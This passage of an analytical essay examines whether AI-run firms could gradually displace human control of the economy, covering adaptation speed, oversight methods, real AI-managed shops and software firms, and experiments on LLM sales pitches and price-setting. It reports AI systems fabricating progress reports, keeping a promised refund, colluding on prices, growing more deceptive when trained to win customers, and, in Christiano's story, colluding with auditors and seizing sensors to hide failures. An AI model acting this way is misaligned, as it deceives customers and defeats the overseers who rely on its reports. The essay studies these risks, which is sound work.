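Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with honest advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident that great powers would restrain themselves. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology and that humanity would die out this century as a result, compared with about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single AI.

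This argument assumes that leaders would act because they fear death, so it applies mainly to extinction. Leaders would have much less reason to stop a production web that left them rich and safe but took away most people's influence.

### Why adoption could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will have a long time to respond. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it and its effects will spread over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same class as electricity.

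They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers build more capable models | Computing costs, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | Companies turn models into products | Mistakes are costly, and much of what organizations know is not written down |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Users have to learn what works and change their habits |
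| Diffusion | Organizations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Firms must reorganize, and many people have to agree |

Self-driving cars show the difference between the first two stages. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Driving software also improves with practice, but it took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let it practice on public roads until it was fairly good.

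The last stage can take a long time, as it did with electricity. At first, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. Large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

If the stages happen in sequence, faster AI research barely shortens the whole process. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research takes 1 year and the other stages take 3, 5 and 20. If research became instantaneous, the total would fall from 29 years to 28.

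Law and liability slow adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a hospital program that seemed good at predicting sepsis but missed two thirds of cases once doctors used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

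They agree that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, as it did in meatpacking, mining and steamboats. They say those companies could leave other people to pay for accidents, and that the neglect ended when regulation made the companies pay. They think safety already helps firms compete in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise lost its license. They do not expect countries to compete by loosening safety rules, because a country with lax rules suffers most of the resulting accidents itself.

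That last point does not fit the production web well. A country that loosens its rules for AI-run firms gets an economic boom immediately, while the damage to water and air comes much later and falls partly on its neighbors.

The theory has held up reasonably well on evidence from the people who proposed it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan said that the last stage had hardly begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. His team had also found that the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. If an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time always succeeds at the same tasks, a firm can use it for those, but if it might fail at any task, the firm can hardly leave it unsupervised.

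Narayanan limits his claim to a world without a sudden break from past trends. AI systems that design better successors could cause such a break, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if one happens. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to remain. For instance, a better AI can propose a new drug quickly, but the clinical trials may take 10 to 15 years.

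New companies are a more immediate problem for the theory. It takes decades to reorganize an old factory, but a company that starts with AI managers has nobody to retrain. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point about criminals, who can use AI to do harm without slow organizational change. A new company would still need permits, insurance and customers, so the law might slow it down more than habit would.

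### Control without constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Critch about board check-ins. They write that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, usually either the person approves decisions without really reviewing them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. But they regard requiring approval for every decision as an extreme form of control, and list others that take much less time.

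Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. A steelmaker, for example, could let its AI buy ore in seconds but give it no authority to buy land or change its own permissions. Software could watch for unusual behavior and call in a person only when it found some. An automatic cutoff could stop all trading if losses passed a set limit, as stock exchanges now do. Regular audits could look for problems the other measures missed.

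When control is cheaper, a firm also gains less by dropping it, so in the two-firm game even a small fine would deter it from doing so.

These methods protect a firm against mistakes it would regret, but they do much less to prevent harm to other people. A mine could slowly drain a region's groundwater while staying within every limit its owner has set, so someone outside the firm has to set a limit on groundwater use.

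### Rival AI systems as checks

In Critch's story, the number of competing AI systems makes the process harder to stop. Supporters of a decentralized AI economy argue that having many systems could also protect people, because nobody would have to trust any one of them.

A government could use one developer's AI to audit a firm that runs on another's. Two systems with unrelated designs are less likely to share a flaw or collude. A mining company that caught a competitor lying about its water use would also have good reason to report the lie. Even if AI systems became too powerful for people to defeat, two of them in a conflict might be so evenly matched that human support would decide the winner.

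Narayanan and Kapoor add that the people checking an AI system have advantages over it. They can examine its internal workings and use simpler, more reliable systems to watch more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against relying on a single model. In the 2000s, so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one flaw could expose them all to the same malicious program.

AI auditors catch more violations together when they have different blind spots. Suppose five auditors each miss 30 per cent of serious violations. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same violation only about 0.24 per cent of the time. But if they share a blind spot that hides one violation in ten from all of them, they miss about 10 per cent together, and adding more auditors with the same blind spot hardly helps.

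Cybersecurity gives some reason to think institutions can adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan note that free programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these programs, but so could the people who maintained the software, which became more secure as a result. The change was disruptive, though, and at one stage teenagers could bring down major shopping sites.

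Those defenders wanted to fix their software, whereas customers of a production web might be happy with it as it is. Rival firms also have more reason to expose a competitor's cheating than to ask for rules that would bind them too. A mining company may report a rival that uses too much water, but it gains nothing from a law requiring that humans run every mining company, including itself.

AI could make cooperation easier for everyone by finding partners, negotiating terms and checking that each side keeps its word. Citizens and governments could use this to reach agreements that are now too slow or expensive. The firms could use it too, and faster dealmaking draws them together in Critch's story.

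### How long adaptation takes

For institutions to adapt, people have to detect a harm, agree on a response and enforce it. They then have to watch how firms react and start again if the response fails. Adaptive capacity is the ability to complete this loop before the harm becomes irreversible. In the simplest case, that requires

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{agree}} + T_{\text{enforce}} < T_{\text{close}},$$

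where the terms on the left are the times the three steps take and $T_{\text{close}}$ is the time until nobody can safely stop the production web.

In an example with invented numbers, AI-run firms begin with 1 per cent of a country's output and their share doubles every two years. It becomes too late to stop them at 50 per cent, which they reach after about eleven years. If people notice a serious problem when the share reaches 8 per cent, in year six, then take four years to agree on a law and three more to enforce it, the law takes full effect in year thirteen, nearly two years too late.

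The result depends heavily on how fast the firms grow and when people notice:

| Share doubles every | People notice at | Years left | Result if the response takes seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 per cent | 2.6 | 4.4 years late |
| 2 years | 8 per cent | 5.3 | 1.7 years late |
| 2 years | 2 per cent | 9.3 | 2.3 years to spare |
| 4 years | 8 per cent | 10.6 | 3.6 years to spare |

Growth would probably slow down as the share rose, which would leave more time than the table shows.

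Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would lengthen the time before the loop closes. The policies they recommend would mostly shorten the time it takes to detect a problem. The two want companies to report AI failures, governments to protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems, and researchers to study how people actually use AI.

Agreeing on new rules may be the slowest step. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policymaking is hampered by procedures and veto points accumulated over decades. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules. In their 2025 guide, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of how slowly institutions adopt new tools. Slow adoption is only reassuring if rules change faster than firms do, and air traffic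 control is a government service rather than a firm.

AI might help institutions adapt. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Shulman discussed how trustworthy AI advisers could have improved the response to COVID-19. An adviser could tell a government which regulation or official was delaying a vaccine and how much sooner the vaccine would arrive if the government made a change. Leaders would then find it harder to claim they hadn't known. But people already wanted a vaccine, whereas acting on a warning about a production web would mean giving up an economic boom.

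Governments could also agree on rules in advance. A law might require human approval of major decisions in any industry where AI-run firms produced more than 5 per cent of output. This would avoid most of the four years of negotiation in the example, as long as officials could measure that share and legislators didn't repeal the law when it began to cost money.

A temporary halt to AI development could also give institutions more time to adapt. Shulman thinks a pause would do much more good later, and that a voluntary pause now could use up the willingness to pause when it matters more. The risk in waiting is that a government might not recognize the right moment while it can still act.

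### When oversight works and then fails

A week after Critch's post appeared, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people complete the loop many times and still lose control of AI. He imagined a society that handles AI more competently than he expects, but he also made alignment somewhat harder and the outcome worse.

In the story, investment software puts its clients' money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's software colludes with the auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People discover these failures and respond by penalizing systems for frauds that come to light later, installing more sensors and auditing the auditors. Each correction works, so they reasonably trust AI with more of the economy.

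But the corrections teach the systems to avoid only the harm that people will eventually discover. Factories mostly make parts for other factories, and nobody understands what most of these factories are for. Eventually, the systems can ensure that the recorded results look good by taking over the sensors and the people who might correct the record.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect developers to catch such systems much earlier. They argue that people won't give an AI important tasks until it has performed well on minor ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Christiano's story includes that kind of early failure, but the redesign removes only the visible symptom and leaves the cause. Much therefore depends on whether people get better at detecting deception faster than AI systems get better at hiding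 it.

A participant in the original debate used the term "constant vigilance" for the hopeful alternative, in which people would keep slightly misaligned but honest systems in check by improving oversight and reducing the pressure to compete. He thought Critch believed this could work, at least in some circumstances, while Christiano thought it was nearly always easier to fix the misalignment itself. Christiano's story does not show that vigilance must fail, because he chose to make every machine in it misaligned. Christiano also told a reader that he expects people in reality to have more time to work on these problems and to make much more progress.

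### Harm that arrives with benefits

Detection gets harder as the economy becomes more complicated. Christiano explains in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI systems would be numerous and fast, and that each would have seen far more data about its field than any person could. People today usually have to understand a field to use AI in it, but AI could take over that task too.

Shulman expects leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, not as they have to climate change. Another participant agreed that if AI caused a series of worsening accidents, it would be strange for governments to continue as before. He also thought the many nuclear near misses suggested a strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can look back on a record of near misses only if they survived.

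A production web might give few such warnings. For most of Critch's story, people get richer every year, so a politician who wants to slow the web down has to take away something voters enjoy to prevent a harm they can't see.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a car or a plane crashes, investigators can usually find out why, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. Parts of a production web would resemble transport, because a collapsed building has a known location and owner. The loss of human control over the economy would be more like the harm from social media, because many firms would contribute to it and there would be no obvious moment when the damage occurred.

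### Slow and fast versions

This makes gradual versions of the story harder to detect, but they also give people more chances to respond. The same participant pointed out that every slow version needs governments and boards to keep failing for years, even though they have both reasons and opportunities to stop. He couldn't find an exact precedent for such a failure, but he thought the response to COVID-19 and the years before the Second World War came close.

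Suppose people have a 30 per cent chance each year of recognizing the problem and dealing with it. If each year is independent, the probability that they fail ten years in a row is only about 3 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that some lasting obstacle, such as a deadlocked legislature, makes success impossible, that probability rises to about 22 per cent. A slow version of the scenario is therefore much more plausible if the same obstacle blocks every attempt than if people merely make a new mistake each year.

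In version 1d, programs have arrangements with almost every major company within five months, so the story doesn't depend on such a series of failures. A legislature that took four years to agree on a law would still be debating it, and people would have to rely mostly on rules and automatic limits already in place. But the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe make this pace very hard to believe, because nearly every major company would have to change how it does business in those five months.

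The participant concluded that a slower transition would make both kinds of disaster less likely, but would do more to prevent a takeover by a single AI than a failure among many competing AIs. If AI develops slowly, most of the remaining danger could therefore come from competition.

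## Can AI-run firms outcompete firms run by people?

Competition removes people from management only if firms do better without them. Since 2025, a few companies and one journalist have put AI systems in charge of real businesses, nearly all of them tiny. Most have lost money. The ones that did well have not yet been tested fairly, because the people who ran the trials supplied most of the figures and never gave a human manager the same business to run.

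### Shops and a café

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without the model's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

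The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic thought better tools and models would fix many of these mistakes, and pointed out that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect if it can match people in some jobs at a lower cost.

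Later models improved, and by late 2025 the leading ones could run the machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the company's work. Another machine, in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, started with $1,000 and, Futurism reports, bankrupted itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had talked it into giving away its stock, and a real competitor would have a much stronger motive to try the same thing.

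The sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for seven vending machines, or about $2,000 per machine before costs.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a later, more ambitious attempt by Andon Labs. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna interviewed job applicants, found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush.

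The shop, Andon Market, had lost about $13,000 by the time Bloomberg wrote about it, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of the article, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and two full-time employees would cost more than $200 a day even at the city's minimum wage of roughly $19 an hour, which leaves little for stock. The estimate is therefore too low unless it means earnings after paying for stock. Business had not improved much by September 2026, when Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local news site's account of a shop with no customers.

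People did more than physical work in this trial. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, Andon Labs staff sort out the wages. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, and says that Luna asks its human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. This is close to Critch's board check-in, except that the AI decides when to hold one, so it won't ask for help with a mistake it hasn't noticed, such as ordering too many candles.

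Andon Labs put Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café with human baristas. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that in the first weeks Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The café opened in mid-April 2026 and soon had sales of more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its starting budget was left, according to *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026).

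In September 2026, the company offered its software, Pion, to outsiders through a waiting list. A user sets a general direction, and a coordinating agent divides the work among other agents that have email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts. The Russian report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) says that the businesses already running on Pion, including vending machines, still lose money. This seems to conflict with the claim that the machine at Anthropic was profitable in late 2025. That machine may have made a profit while the group as a whole made a loss, but confirming this would require proper accounts.

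A shop is also a poor test of speed, the advantage that matters most in Critch's story. An agent that can close a deal in minutes gains nothing from its speed when there are no customers. Rent and wages are the main costs, and an AI manager reduces neither. New shops often lose money at first under human managers too, so the $13,000 loss is weak evidence of whether a person would have done better with the same lease and location.

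### Software companies

Online businesses are a better test, since an agent can do most of the work itself. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded one, HurumoAI, and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents, including a co-chief executive, a head of technology and a head of human resources. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that within three months the agents produced a working prototype of an app that browses the web for people who are trying not to procrastinate. By May 2026 the app had some users but had earned nothing.

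Ratliff, the other chief executive, had to prompt the agents constantly. He estimated that a tenth of what they told him was made up. One agent reported a 40 per cent improvement in the app's performance on phones when nobody had done any development. Inventions like this then stayed in the agents' memory as facts. If one report in ten is false and the manager can't tell which, he has to check all ten. Ratliff found that being the only human executive gave him more work, although the agents were in some ways easier to manage than people.

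The most favorable results come from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup that buys small online businesses and runs them with a network of agents named Steve. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Skyfall's own figures as of November 2026. Monthly revenue at one business had risen by 127.7 per cent, a second was still 3 per cent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess. According to Skyfall's press release, revenue at the second business had been falling for five years and has now stabilized, which would be an achievement if it lasts.

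The first result is impressive, but several things could explain it. A business can double its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. The press release also gives no dollar amounts, and if revenue rose from $1,000 to $2,277 a month, that might take only a few dozen subscribers. The release measures growth over the last quarter but says only that Steve has run the business for more than two months, so some of the growth may have come earlier. Finally, Skyfall chose which business to buy, and a neglected business often has easy improvements that any new owner, human or not, could make.

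Steve also has more human supervision than Skyfall first planned. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes the July plan, in which people would keep only legal duties such as signing documents and filing taxes, and the AI would double a company's revenue within six months. By November, a human owner was setting the direction and approving the most important decisions.

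Skyfall's software sorts every decision into one of four classes: Steve may act, act and notify the owner, ask for approval, or not act at all. For example, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and require her approval for larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognize this as control without constant approval. But the owner may raise the limit as the business grows. Suppose it handles 200 refunds a week and one in ten is above $30, so she has 20 to approve. If the business grows fifty-fold, she will have 1,000 a week, and she will probably raise the limit long before then. Even a careful owner might do this, and for refunds it would be harmless.

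Steve can also rewrite parts of itself, within the owner's rules. When two of its agents kept handing the same website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it, Steve made a coordinating agent responsible for settling such disputes. Steve is a modest version of the engineer assistant in Critch's story.

### Simulated companies

Simulations give every model the same business, which allows a comparison that the real trials don't. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. All models failed in late 2024, and one emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had passed the human reference score.

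The company then made the test harder by adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, so the best of these models made about 13 per cent of that.

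Whether AI has beaten people at running a vending machine or fallen far short of them depends on the version of the test. The $63,000 is an estimate of what a strong strategy could earn. An AI-run firm only has to beat its actual competitors, and few real shopkeepers follow the best possible strategy.

The scores may also overstate the models' ability. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". If a real shop did this regularly, customers would leave bad reviews and complain to the card company.

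A newer model, Claude Opus 5, averaged $11,182 in August 2026, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the model was competing against two rival AI systems and the models also discussed fixing prices. Progress since 2024 has been fast on any version of the test. But in Skyfall's own simulator, a theme park game from late 2025, people ran the park several times better than the leading AI agents.

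### Faster work, but not much more output

Most firms that use AI still have human managers, and they show where people slow things down. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey, found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

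Flat profits may mean that agents don't help much yet. But profits could also stay flat if agents work well and every competitor adopts them, because the savings then go to customers as lower prices. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms keep automating even though none of them gains an advantage over the others. Flat profits are therefore weaker evidence against the production web than they seem, and data on prices and output would be more useful.

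The data on programming are better. In July 2026, He and co-authors reported that pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, had doubled. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

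A simple calculation shows what could produce such a gap. Suppose coding takes up a share $c$ of the time behind each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30 per cent if

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/2.8} = 1.3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \approx 0.36.$$

On these assumptions, 64 per cent of the work is something other than coding, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. The calculation is rough, since 180 per cent is the top of the range and releases may have changed in size.

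This kind of bottleneck can protect people's role. As long as software can't decide what customers need, a firm that wants to grow has to employ people who can, and those people become more valuable as the rest of its work gets cheaper.

But firms also try to remove bottlenecks. Suppose review by people takes 20 of the 64 remaining units of time. The table shows how much faster the firm would become if it dropped the review.

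| | Before AI | Coding 2.8 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 36 | 13 | 0 |
| Review by people | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everything else | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Total time | 100 | 77 | 64 |
| Gain in speed from dropping review | 25 per cent | 35 per cent | 45 per cent |

The gain from dropping the reviewers nearly doubles, even though they work exactly as they did before. Whether a firm drops them depends on what they catch. Dropping review would be foolish with agents like Ratliff's, which fabricated a tenth of their reports. As agents get more reliable, review prevents fewer losses, which adds to the pressure to drop it.

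Dockworkers went through a similar change. In the middle of the twentieth century, ships spent much of their time in port while men loaded them by hand. This gave the dockers' unions great power and shipping companies a strong reason to look for another method, which they found in containers. On the US West Coast, the union accepted machines in 1960 in return for guaranteed pay and money for early retirement, and within a generation most of the work had gone. The workers in Critch's scenario also leave with generous packages, and the Canadian news site BetaKit reported that Skyfall would offer one to staff at any company it bought.

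A firm can also lose effective review without cutting any reviewers. If the number of pull requests doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, each request gets half as much attention or waits in a queue.

The disappointing downloads suggest that firms selling to people are limited by the time customers have to try new software, however much of their own work they automate. A firm that sells to other firms' agents would avoid this limit, which gives AI-run firms a reason besides speed to trade with one another. But those agents' purchases must still ultimately serve people, unless the firms have come to produce only for one another.

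### How near is a physical closed loop?

The AI-run businesses so far depend on people as workers, suppliers and customers, which a closed loop rules out. People stock the shelves and make the coffee, and Luna hired painters to paint the walls. Many of the suppliers are ordinary companies, and the customers are human.

Replacing those painters requires robots that can handle unfamiliar jobs. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, reports that Skild AI, which sells software for controlling robots, reached annualized revenue of $100 million ten months after launch. The company says its newest model can learn from a single video. The growth is fast, but from a low base. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, compared with more than 3 billion workers worldwide, and most of those robots repeat a few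 movements in a fixed place.

Mining is more automated than many people would expect. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. People still maintain the machines, and other companies make them. Power stations also need few people to run them but many to build and repair them, and large transformers can take years to arrive.

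Chips look like the hardest part. The most advanced ones depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which relies on thousands of suppliers. A production web would have to take over that whole supply chain or find a simpler way to make computers. It could perhaps manage with older chips, though its software would run more slowly.

A closed loop also has to replace its own machines before they wear out. Let $w$ be the years of robot labor needed to make one robot, counting the mining, the power and the chips as well as the assembly, and let $L$ be how many years a robot lasts. If robots do nothing but make more robots, their number grows each year at the rate

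$$g = \frac{1}{w} - \frac{1}{L}.$$

If a robot takes 2 years of labor to make and lasts 8 years (both invented values), the growth rate is 0.375 a year, and the population doubles in a little under two years. If it takes 8 years of labor to make, the population only just replaces itself. Today's robots can't do many of the steps, so no amount of their labor would be enough. The self-copying factories in version 1d of Critch's story are a very long way from anything that exists.

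People could keep a good deal of power over a production loop that was almost closed. If robots did 98 per cent of the work and a few thousand engineers in two or three countries did the rest, the governments of those countries could stop the web from growing. But they could not shut it down quickly, because machines that last eight years would keep working for years without new chips. Any threat to stop its growth would therefore have to come early.

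All this makes a physical closed loop look much further away than AI management. The fourth claim in Critch's chain could therefore stay false for decades after the second came true. In the meantime, people might work for AI managers and buy from AI-run firms without controlling either, as Luna's two employees do on a very small scale. As long as wages held up, people would at worst be comfortable but powerless. This arrangement would not last if AI also sped up robotics research, though new mines and chip plants would still take years to build.

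### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be AI-run firms gaining market share from similar rivals, according to audited accounts, without people rescuing them. An investor could test this by buying many small online businesses and randomly assigning them to different kinds of management.

The most important comparison is between two groups of firms with the same AI. In one group, the AI would make all decisions within the law. In the other, it would do the same work, but a person would approve the important decisions. Comparing AI-run firms with firms that use no AI would mostly show whether AI is useful, while the production web depends on whether removing the person makes a firm more competitive. The difference between the two groups would show how much competitiveness a firm loses by checking in with its board, a figure that was assumed in the earlier two-firm game.

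Two or three businesses are far too few. Suppose annual profit growth varies between small businesses with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 40$ percentage points, and that dropping human approval adds $\Delta = 20$ points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

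businesses. An advantage of 5 points could still be decisive over a decade of competition, but detecting it would take about 1,000 businesses in each group.

The accounts would also have to include the cost of human help. If a business makes $1,000 a month but its developers spend 30 unpaid hours a month fixing it, and their time is worth $60 an hour, it actually loses $800 a month. Staff would need to record every intervention, including those that seem trivial, and an outside auditor would need to see the records. The trial should run for at least a couple of years, because an unsupervised manager's worst mistakes may be rare. It should also include firms that sell to other firms, where a quick reply can win an order and where Critch expects AI to replace people first.

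If firms that required human approval did as well as the others, most boards would have no commercial reason to drop it. If they fell behind by a few points a year, a modest tax or fine could make up the difference. A gap of 20 points would be much harder to close, and even boards that wanted to keep human approval would find it difficult to do so for long.

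## How AI systems behave when they compete and trade with one another

No real market yet consists mainly of AI-run firms, so researchers have built simulated ones. The results are relevant to two steps in Critch's story, in which competition makes AI systems serve people less well and automated firms come to prefer automated partners. In most of these experiments the sellers, the buyers or both are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

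### Training a model to win customers

The most direct test of the first step is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small, freely available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to win sales, votes or attention on social media, then measured how often the models misled people. The sales experiment had five steps.

1. The model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches for it.
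2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different life stories. Each customer compared the pitches, commented on them and chose one.
3. El and Zou kept the pitch that most customers preferred, and did the same for 1,024 products.
4. They trained the model to write more like the winning pitches. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' comments.
5. The trained model competed against the untrained one on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that the product descriptions didn't support.

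The table gives the results for the version with comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests against the original.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
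| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

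The evidence from sales is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches in three rounds. In two of them it flagged 26 of the 1,024 pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other round, in which it flagged 18 before and 28 after. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside 14 per cent more deception, but these figures come from different versions of the training. Qwen also made more misleading pitches after training but sold hardly any more than before.

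The change in Qwen's social media posts is much too large to be chance. The number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49. But copying the winners can't fully explain it. Even if a false post had beaten a true one every time, the share of winning posts that were false would have been only

$$1-(1-0.0166)^2 \approx 3.3 \text{ per cent},$$

because that is how often at least one of two posts is false. The trained model reached 4.8 per cent. It may have picked up a more sensational style from the winners and then applied it too widely, or the training may have made it less accurate in general. El and Zou could find out by training another copy on randomly chosen posts.

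The results also depend on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18 per cent on average, but false claims in election messages did not increase.

Real people responded to the trained Llama's pitches about as well as the simulated customers did, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, none of these customers received the product, whereas an actual buyer who found that the case wasn't silicone could return it and leave a bad review. The experiment shows what happens when sellers compete on first impressions, but many firms in a production web would trade with the same partners for years. A steelmaker would soon notice if its supplier lied about the quality of the ore. The result applies better to harm that customers never see, such as a mine's effect on groundwater.

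Hendrycks's argument about natural selection depends on whether buyers reward bad behavior. In this experiment, buyers seem to have rewarded it, but not consistently, and the reward was least clear in sales.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also fail their customers by keeping prices high. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and co-authors let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war, although nobody had programmed them to collude and they couldn't communicate.

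It was unclear how much this mattered for real markets, because such programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). Language models don't have to learn a market from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that they reach high prices quickly and without any instruction to collude, partly because they avoid moves that could start a price war. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions changed the prices substantially, so some of the collusion in such experiments may come from the wording. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where the sellers had several products, the models divided the market between them.

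A newer study, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), used a market where collusion is harder. Two sellers offer the same product, and the cheaper one gets every customer. If one charges 10 dollars, the other can take the whole market by charging 9.99. In theory, sellers who think only about the current round undercut each other until the price is barely above the cost of making one more unit.

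Most conventional learning programs eventually reach competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in all 28 possible combinations, including each program against itself, and 25 of the pairs had reached competitive prices after ten million rounds. But programs that learned only from their own profits needed at least 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 270 years at one price change a day.

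Language models adapted much faster, and their prices depended on how the researchers set up the models. In one setup, two models each saw the full record of recent prices, including their rival's, and named a new price every round. They kept prices high even though either could have taken the whole market with a small price cut. In another, two models each received only a summary of past results every 25 rounds and answered with a set of probabilities for different prices. They moved towards the competitive price.

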